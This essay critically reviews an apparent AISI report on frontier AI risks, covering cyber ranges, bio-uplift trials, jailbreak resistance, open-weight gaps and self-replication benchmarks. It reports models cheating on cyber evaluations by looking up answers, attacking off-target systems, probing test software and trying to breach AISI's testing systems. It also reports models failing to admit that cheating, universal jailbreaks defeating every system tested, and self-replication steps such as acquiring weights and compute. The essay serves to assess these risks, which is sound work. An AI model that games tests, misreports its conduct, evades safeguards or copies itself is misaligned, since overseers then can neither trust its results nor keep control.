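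AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

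Constantin's headline uses the fastest run. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, about three times the headline figures. The result is almost as significant at the median, since $168 is still very cheap for breaking into a hardened network.

The test conditions matter more, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats about them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services.

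Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the report's trend understated how quickly capability would grow, but weaker evidence about how a real attack would go. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, did not wait for better evidence about real attacks before warning organisations. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that AI progress changes the calculation of risk "for all organisations".

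Open-weight models are also catching up with closed models faster. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A shorter gap gives defenders less time before anyone can download a model with the same skills and strip out its safeguards.

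### Models that cheat on the tests

Cheating could mean that the scores are too high. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models in the study had tried to cheat on cyber tasks without being prompted to. AISI counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

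Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because AISI used another language model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Constantin wrote that most "would not admit" to wrongdoing. AISI was more cautious and said that some models may really have misunderstood the rules.

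The subtitle of AISI's post refers to cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", although the analysis covers only cyber tests. The opening of the report's executive summary had similarly omitted the word "cyber".

Undetected cheating by models would support the charge of overstatement. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, searched its old test records and found that models had successfully cheated on cyber and coding benchmarks, in some cases by looking up answers online. AISI says it manually reviews the records behind its published results and, to the best of its knowledge, they include no successful cheating. That assurance is reasonable, but AISI's reviewers may have missed some cases.

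Even so, cheating probably cannot explain the trend in the December 2025 report. The five models are newer than the ones in the report, so their cheating rates are only a rough guide. But even if 14% of all apprentice-level runs had been successful cheats that AISI missed, the score would fall from 50% to 36%, which is still four times the 2023 figure. Cheating also does not easily explain Zero Energy, where the models had to recover an administrator's password data from a network with no planted solution. The router mistake does show, however, that a model can benefit from an accident in the test.

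The study is more worrying for future measurements. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. (In the August 2026 incident, agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.) Cheating had also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for cheating takes time, and AISI warned that evaluators under pressure to keep up with new releases may struggle to do the checks a reliable result requires.

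## The biology trend: outperforming PhD experts and helping novices

In AISI's cyber tests a model attacks a computer directly, but in biology a person usually still has to do the work by hand, so a model can know a great deal and make little difference to what that person achieves. The report's biology findings cover four things: models' scores on written questions, their advice on failed experiments, the written plans people can produce with their help, and novices' success at real laboratory work. AISI published plenty of evidence on the written questions but almost none on laboratory work, which matters most for judging the danger.

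### Beating PhD holders on written tests

AISI's question sets cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Models overtook the biology specialists in early 2024 and the chemistry specialists in the third quarter of that year. The best models now score about 61% on the biology questions, compared with 38% for the specialists. The evidence is solid within its limits, because AISI put the same questions to people and to a long series of models.

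AISI overstated the finding in its blog post. It wrote in the heading that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", but in the text below it described chemistry as still catching up. It also conceded that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives. In the executive summary, AISI limited the claim to "some domain-specific expertise", which is closer to what it measured.

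The troubleshooting result comes from a subset of the same questions, so it is not independent confirmation. AISI described common problems with experiments, asked for advice, and had language models grade the answers. A model first outscored the specialists in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. AISI calls this "lab-based troubleshooting" in its list of milestones, but the test consisted of written questions and answers.

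The executive summary describes the best models as "up to 90% better" than experts. The specialists scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so the best models scored about 84% (44 × 1.9 = 83.6). That is an excellent result, but it doesn't mean that experiments go 90% better with a model's help. Relative figures also depend on how hard the test is. If the specialists had scored 80%, a perfect score would have been only 25% better.

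In another test, closer to what a beginner needs, AISI gave models photographs along with questions a novice might ask while trying to follow instructions. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than a PhD student's. In mid-2025, a model beat specialists for the first time, on two of the three sets of questions. AISI thought this could "significantly widen access" to troubleshooting advice, though that depends on novices thinking to send photographs.

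### Plans on paper

A protocol is a set of written instructions for an experiment. An expert takes several hours to write one for a complex task, and a model takes a few seconds. AISI had language models grade other models' protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

AISI then checked "select protocols" in a wet lab (where people handle biological or chemical materials) to see whether the scores were meaningful. In the executive summary, it dropped "select" and wrote that the protocols had "been proven feasible". It did not publish how many protocols it tried, how it chose them or how many worked. Withholding the details of dangerous procedures is sensible, but publishing the number that worked would hardly have helped anyone misuse them.

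The grading should be treated with some caution. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, described AISI's method as of December 2024, using a harmless example from plant science. The automatic graders rated 86% of the best model's plans as feasible, but human experts who checked a small sample of plans that the graders had passed marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the plan did not name a particular component that the scoring guide required, an omission the graders tended to miss. It isn't clear that the omission would have ruined the experiment, and AISI may well have fixed the grading problem by 2025. Better grading would not remove a more basic doubt, however. Pencharz and colleagues considered it unclear whether good written plans predict success in the laboratory, because work there involves trial and error.

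The best-known number in this part of the report, the odds ratio of 4.7 for non-experts writing virus-recovery protocols, measures people's performance rather than models'. AISI gave a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, but not the number of participants, either group's success rate, or how it graded the protocols. The study was probably not tiny, because an ordinary 95% interval this narrow, from a simple comparison of two groups, would require at least about 260 protocols.

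Without the success rates, however, nobody outside AISI can tell how much difference the models made. Suppose 10% of the internet group succeeded. Their odds were one to nine, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52 for the group using models, which is a success rate of 34% (0.52 divided by 1.52). The table shows how much this result depends on the internet group's success rate.

| Success with internet only | Success with AI, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 | Times as likely |
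|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

Transformer wrote that AI made success "almost five times more likely". This would be roughly right only if hardly anyone in the internet group had succeeded. AISI correctly wrote of "significantly higher odds", but many readers confuse odds with probability. AISI could have prevented the mistake by printing each group's success rate.

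Transformer wrongly added that AISI had "tested the capability in a real-world wet lab". AISI checked only some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory, and it did not report that anyone had carried out the plans the non-experts wrote. The two results are in neighbouring paragraphs of the report, so they are easy to confuse, but Transformer's wording implies that the non-experts' plans had succeeded in a lab.

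When Transformer quoted AISI's statement that AI might cut the time for a DNA design task "from weeks to days", it also left out AISI's warning that models still struggled to complete such a design from start to finish.

### Novices in the laboratory

AISI devoted two sentences to its direct evidence that AI helps novices with real laboratory work. It wrote that novices in its internal studies had completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. It did not give the number of participants, their success rates or results for a comparison group. It said it aimed to release more of these results later.

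The missing comparison is the most serious gap, because some novices might have succeeded without AI. The finding about heavier users is also hard to interpret, since the model may have helped them, or the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

The UK government went further in its press release, writing that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". AISI published nothing showing that the work was out of reach before. But the government described the written tests more carefully than AISI's blog post did, writing that models outperformed researchers on "scientific knowledge tests".

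### Are the barriers eroding?

Alarmed readers assume that a shortage of expertise has helped to protect the world from biological weapons. A would-be attacker has to know what to do and how to recover when something goes wrong. If anyone can now get both kinds of help from a chatbot, more people could make a serious attempt. AISI endorsed a mild version of this argument when it wrote that some of these barriers "are eroding", but it was describing a world without robust safeguards. Transformer left out that condition when it quoted the sentence.

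Sceptics answer that passing a test or writing a plan is very different from making an experiment work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made this case in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* in 2025, before the report came out. It said that models were quickly reaching top scores on the published biology tests, but that such tests almost always leave out real-world complications. It also complained that companies revealed too little about most of their other tests for anyone to know what they measured. The same complaint applies to AISI's laboratory studies.

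Biosecurity researchers seem to have said very little in public about the report itself. The clearest response is a single sentence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a paper on a large laboratory trial by the research non-profit Active Site. The paper cites the report and two other studies as examples of hands-on laboratory research that was rare, very small or short. AISI had published too little about its experiments for readers to check which of these descriptions fits. Alex Anwyl-Irvine both contributed to AISI's report and sat on the trial's advisory board.

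The best evidence on the two readings therefore comes from new experiments, which tested much the same generation of models as the report.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

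The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The scientists who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

The trial mainly measured whether participants completed three core tasks, which represented stages in making a virus but used low-risk materials. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result because so few people finished. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

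The study was much more able to detect an effect as large as the one AISI found for written plans. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people in the AI group should have finished, or about 13 at the bottom of AISI's interval. Only four did. These estimates are rough because they rest on just five successes in the internet group, but it seems unlikely that the advantage in writing plans carried over in full to the laboratory.

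AI probably helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The largest gap between the groups on any task was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

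The trial also casts doubt on the government's phrase "out of reach". Five people in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, and more than half of that group grew cells. However, AISI's novices may have faced harder tasks.

Hong and colleagues did not confirm AISI's finding on heavier use of AI. In the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to analyse this way, people who used the models more were not reliably more successful. But the estimate was slightly in the same direction as AISI's and very imprecise, so the two results may not conflict.

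Participants' behaviour helps to explain why the models made so little difference:

- Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading about it.
- In the AI group, 40% never sent the models a picture, so they missed the kind of help that AISI had thought so promising.
- On a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. This fits AISI's finding that they struggled with such designs.
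- AI users lost some of their faith in the models over the eight weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

A much smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues compared access to AI with access to the internet among Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The AI users did somewhat better, but with only ten participants the difference could easily have been chance.

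### The Scale AI study

AI made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The researchers were mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

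Zhang and colleagues described their own result in the same misleading way that Transformer described AISI's. They reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is also an odds ratio, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%.

The study's odds ratio is close to AISI's 4.7, and the two intervals largely overlap. The tasks were different, so the closeness is partly luck, but the study still makes AISI's result more believable. AI gives novices a large advantage when they only have to produce an answer or a plan.

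The comparison with experts is less convincing. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a virology test, for instance, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience of testing AI models or writing prompts for them, so they may have got more out of the models than most beginners would.

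Even so, the novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. Many participants evidently failed to recognise or use the best advice they could get.

The AI group had no advantage in only one test, a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the paper had already supplied what AI would otherwise have helped people find. If so, AI helps novices partly by locating the right source quickly. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this test is weak evidence either way.

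Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the point about expertise, but people acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work, and none of the participants did any laboratory work. Scale AI says it kept the study on computers to limit possible harm, since someone would still have to turn the knowledge into action. The researchers call the effect in a physical laboratory "an urgent open question".

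### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, written plans | Non-experts, number unpublished | Internet only | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 |
| AISI, laboratory work | Novices, number unpublished | Unpublished | Success at hard laboratory tasks | No figures |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
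| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Just over 17% with AI, about 5% without |

The age of the models can't explain much of the gap between the two 2026 studies, because both used leading models from around mid-2025. The studies differ far more in the outcomes they measured. A written plan only has to satisfy a grader, but a novice in the laboratory has to carry out the plan, notice when something has gone wrong, describe the problem well enough to get useful advice, and repeat this for the next task. Hong and colleagues also counted novices as successful only if they completed all three core tasks, whereas AISI's novices may have needed to complete just one.

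This evidence supports the alarm about AI's knowledge of biology, but also the scepticism about how much it helps novices. AISI's claims about written questions and plans hold up well. Its laboratory claim could be literally true, since some novices with AI also succeeded in Active Site's trial, but it doesn't establish whether they needed the AI. Transformer's headline, that AI is making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices, goes further than AISI's published figures or the 2026 trial support.

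The overall risk could be large even if novices gain little. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that Active Site studied the wrong people. Trained biologists can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so they will benefit from a model long before a beginner does. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, the danger from people with some training may have been growing for years. It notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry.

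One reader replied that novices matter because there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so biology PhDs would include an average of 0.2. The essay's author accepted the arithmetic but said experts would still become dangerous first and would do more damage per attempt. The author seems right about the timing, which is a good reason not to treat the trial as reassurance about AI and biological weapons in general, but it doesn't support the claim about novices.

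Models are also getting better at the computer-based parts of the work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists who could program. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, had mixed results on work that needed creativity, and could not complete the whole process. The trial also provides little evidence about novices who could hand an AI-written plan to someone with better laboratory skills.

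Active Site presents its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and wants to repeat the trial as models and their users improve. Today's models are much stronger than the ones its participants used, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

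## The safeguards trend: a 40-fold improvement and a jailbreak for every model

Active Site switched off the models' safety filters for its laboratory trial, and AISI was describing a world without robust safeguards when it said barriers were eroding. How much a public chatbot could help a malicious person therefore depends on how well its maker protects it. AISI found that some safeguards had become much harder to defeat, but its testers still got past the safeguards in every system they tried.

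Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Some pay outsiders to report weaknesses or try to detect and ban malicious users. A universal jailbreak has to defeat these measures reliably, across many requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI red-teamer Davies (2025) distinguished such jailbreaks from tricking a chatbot into a single toxic remark. The talk is dated 1 December 2025, shortly before the report, and gives the fullest public explanation of the jailbreak figures.

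### The two tests behind the figure

AISI compared two unnamed leading models. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer questions about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes, because the expert could reuse a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, more than 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

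This is the effort needed to find a jailbreak. Once someone has found one, the next attacker may need only minutes, as in the first test, unless the company has fixed the weakness. AISI listed faster fixes among the reasons for the progress but gave no figures for how long they took. Some of the 40-fold difference may be due to one company leaving a known weakness unfixed.

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. AISI gave one time per model and no error range, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference was luck, or how another expert would have done. The testers probably also became more skilled between the two tests, in which case the figure understates how much the defences improved. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, but didn't test this.

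A bigger problem is that AISI did not say whether the two models came from the same company. According to Davies, some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. If the two models came from different companies, much of the 40-fold figure could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time.

Safeguards probably did improve. AISI linked the progress to specific new defences, including OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a method of safety training, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. Davies said a seven-hour attack time would have been very welcome news six months earlier. But the 40-fold figure doesn't measure how much any one company improved.

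### How two models became all models

AISI kept most of the limits on the comparison in its executive summary, which mentioned the two models, the six months between them and the restriction to "certain malicious request categories". The UK government's press release omitted all three. Its phrase "between model generations" also suggests successive versions of the same product, which AISI never claimed.

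Other outlets broadened the comparison as they retold it. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), from a British technology news site, has a balanced headline but applies the 40-fold figure to AISI's testing as a whole.

| Source | What it compared | Period | Limited to biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Two models | Six months | Yes |
| UK government | "Model generations" | Not given | No |
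| Computer Weekly | "Multiple model generations" | Not given | No |
| UKTN | Earlier and later tests | Not given | No |
| MLex | AISI's tests in general | Two years | No |

The Guardian inferred from the comparison that models had become much safer. That goes too far even for the second model, because AISI showed only that it was harder to misuse in one way. The Guardian could fairly have written that the best protection against biological misuse had become much harder to defeat.

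The press release's failure to mention biology probably misled readers most, because they would naturally assume that the improvement applied to cyber-attacks as well. AISI described biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas and found that jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find.

### Every system broken, some much faster than others

AISI said it had jailbroken every system it tried to, but did not say how many that was. It tested more than 30 systems in all, but some of those tests measured abilities rather than safeguards.

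AISI also wrote that its universal jailbreaks drew out forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. This matters because a jailbreak would be much less dangerous if it also made the model's answers worse. The claim is in slight tension with the warning that the two-model comparison did not measure accuracy. Presumably AISI checked accuracy in other tests, but it published no numbers.

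A 100% success rate is also a blunt measure. It would be the same whether each attack took ten minutes or three months, so it can't show improvement. Attack times can, but only for the models and requests that AISI happened to time. Davies gave some approximate times that show how much depends on the choice:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
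| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The second row is perhaps the most revealing, because it concerns a single model. That model would have seemed well protected in tests on biology alone, but almost defenceless in tests on other harmful requests. Davies thought this explained much of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A company can truthfully describe a new model as robust on the same day that people on social media truthfully show it producing something awful.

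Companies have some good reasons to protect biology first. AISI pointed out that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users. Cyber security is harder because a request to find flaws in software may come from the people who maintain it. But safeguards were patchy even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

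AISI also tested whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan. In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097).

That is a weak relationship, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Davies acknowledged a slight tendency for more capable models to do better, and also called the benchmark flawed. The contest covered many kinds of harmful request and recorded how often attacks succeeded, so its results aren't directly comparable with the hours in the biology tests.

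AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. The large differences between categories in a single model are better evidence for this than the R² figure, which shows only that capability is not the main cause. Within one model, capability is the same across categories and only the protection differs. The conclusion is encouraging because companies with weak safeguards could improve them, but it also means that nobody should expect the problem to go away as models get smarter.

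### Whether "improving" and "lagging behind" can both be fair

Leung called safeguards "a really positive story", while Werner's headline was that capabilities were outrunning them. Both were referring to the same few pages of results.

Leung had good evidence that safeguards were "improving" compared with earlier ones, but mainly for the best-defended models and for biological misuse. AISI itself wrote of "certain AI systems". Leung's remark seems fair as a description of what some companies had achieved, but the government's phrase "huge strides" seems to describe the whole industry.

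"Lagging behind" compares safeguards with the danger they are supposed to contain. AISI's data don't show which was growing faster, but they support the weaker claim that protection was inadequate. An expert could defeat the safeguards on even the stronger model in the comparison in about a working day, and many models and kinds of request had far less protection. Werner's article was more careful than its headline, noting that some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat and that the remaining weaknesses were mostly outside areas such as biology.

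The two summaries are therefore compatible, because safeguards can improve every year and still fail. People who prefer one to the other mostly disagree about how much protection is enough. A seven-hour obstacle may be plenty for someone who thinks models add little to what a would-be attacker could do with the internet, a view that Active Site's results on novices give some support. People more worried about trained biologists, or about a group that could assign several people to the job, would consider seven hours very little.

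Attackers can also choose which model to target, so they don't need to defeat the best safeguards if a similarly capable model with weaker protection is available. Leung's good news came from the strongest defences, but the risk to the public depends more on the weakest defences among models capable enough to be dangerous. This is a serious objection to treating the 40-fold figure as a measure of public safety, and competition between companies to avoid having the weakest safeguards does not obviously solve it.

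Davies's short talk began with the evidence of "real progress" and ended with a warning that the field was "a long way from cracking it", because attackers had come up with more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved. Davies expected attacks to become more complex, at least where determined people keep trying. The talk is probably the best short summary of AISI's evidence, and it is less optimistic than the press release.

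### Whether safeguards kept improving in 2026

AISI does not appear to have repeated the two-model comparison, so no one can simply extend the trend. In later work it could still break the strongest defences, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against them. If software can do some of the searching for jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a less useful measure of a model's safety.

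In the spring, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several steps. The Decoder wrote that the attack took "just six hours" to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

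The word "just" is slightly misleading. In December 2025, Davies had said that jailbreaking one model for harmful requests outside biology took about ten minutes. Six hours for cyber requests would be 36 times as long, which suggests that strong protection had begun to spread beyond biology. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and Davies did not say which other requests the team had tried. But six hours is still less than the seven AISI had needed for biological misuse in the report, so the result gives no sign that the best defences had become much stronger.

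Tests by other organisations suggest the gap between companies persisted. FAR.AI, a safety research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held out, though other attacks might still break them. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that other developers already had in place, which fits AISI's view that the weaker companies could do better if they invested more.

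Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows a similar spread. In a public contest in November 2026, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most robust model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the first model after roughly 230 tries and the second after about six. These were individual successes, which are easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

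Safeguards against biological misuse could also still be broken. In Gray Swan's separate test of these safeguards, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. Those rates can't be converted into hours of expert effort, so they don't show whether the newest models are harder or easier to break than the ones AISI tested in 2025.

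*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks the way security specialists grade software flaws. The grade would depend on how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. These criteria would cover much of what attack time leaves out. AISI would still need access to the models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI might lose some of that access.

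### What open-weight models change

All the progress so far depends on the company keeping control of its model, so that it can monitor conversations, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer permanently loses those options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect at first, but people with the weights can easily undo it. FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

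This matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI used two sets of outside data to estimate the gap, which was about four months on a broad index of benchmarks and up to eight on METR's measure of task length. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models might concentrate on well-known benchmarks, or that the models might struggle more with long tasks. It called the models "open-source", which strictly means that the code and training process are public too, but the problem for safeguards is the same whenever the weights are public.

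Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, and its safeguards work perfectly. With a gap of four to eight months, an open model would have a similar skill between May and September, with no lasting safeguards. The closed model's safeguards would have delayed access to the skill only until then. The time an expert needs to break a closed model's safeguards, whether seven hours or seventy, matters during those months but very little afterwards.

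AISI made a version of this argument in the report, writing that safeguards would not prevent all misuse but could create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability and attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. It also warned that developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so more and more developers would have to protect their models. On this view, better safeguards are useful mainly because they delay misuse, and how useful they are depends on what governments and companies do with the time. The press release mentioned neither the buffer nor the open models that limit it.

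AISI's later paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates a shorter delay of four to seven months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. On the longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considered the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI bypassed the refusals with little effort.

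Price is unlikely to stop attackers either. A long run on one of the simulated attacks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a gap of about six months. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, slightly overstates how far open models have caught up on capability, since a few months is a long time at the current rate of progress. But the article is right that the safety gap is of a different kind. Developers can close the capability gap by building better open models, but they cannot add monitoring to copies they no longer control.

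The size of the delay is uncertain. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match the big jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the gap could widen again. It also said that the cyber results supported no conclusions about other abilities, and the 40-fold figure is about biology. AISI has published no comparable estimate of how far open models trail in that field, so the delay there could be longer or shorter.

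One possible safeguard that would survive publication of the weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The report mentioned early evidence that this could work without much damage to harmless abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported on a test of the idea in open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but someone with the weights, the missing data and enough skill might be able to restore the knowledge by training the model further.

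## Self-replication and loss of control: early warning or alarm

AISI devoted a chapter of the report to the risk of developers losing control of their models, for example if a model copied itself onto computers its developer didn't know about. It found that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years, but success on these tests is still far from a model escaping.

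### What the 60% counts

AISI plotted results for 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, its own benchmark. The 11 cover four things a model would need to do: obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new computers and keep its access to them. RepliBench tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI did not explain why it left out the other nine tasks. If they were harder, the full set would give a lower score.

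The score is also imprecise because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the standard deviation between tasks were 0.4, the standard error would be 12 percentage points. An error of that size is far too small to explain the rise, but a different set of similar tasks could easily have given 50% or 70%.

The average score doesn't show which stages models fail at. The five top-scoring models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is 7%. Ten attempts would give it slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once, though each failure would give someone a chance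 to notice.

AISI defined self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but it gave models the tasks in its tests. The score therefore measures how well models perform some of the steps when asked, and can't be used to tell whether a model would ever take them unprompted.

### Who kept the caveat

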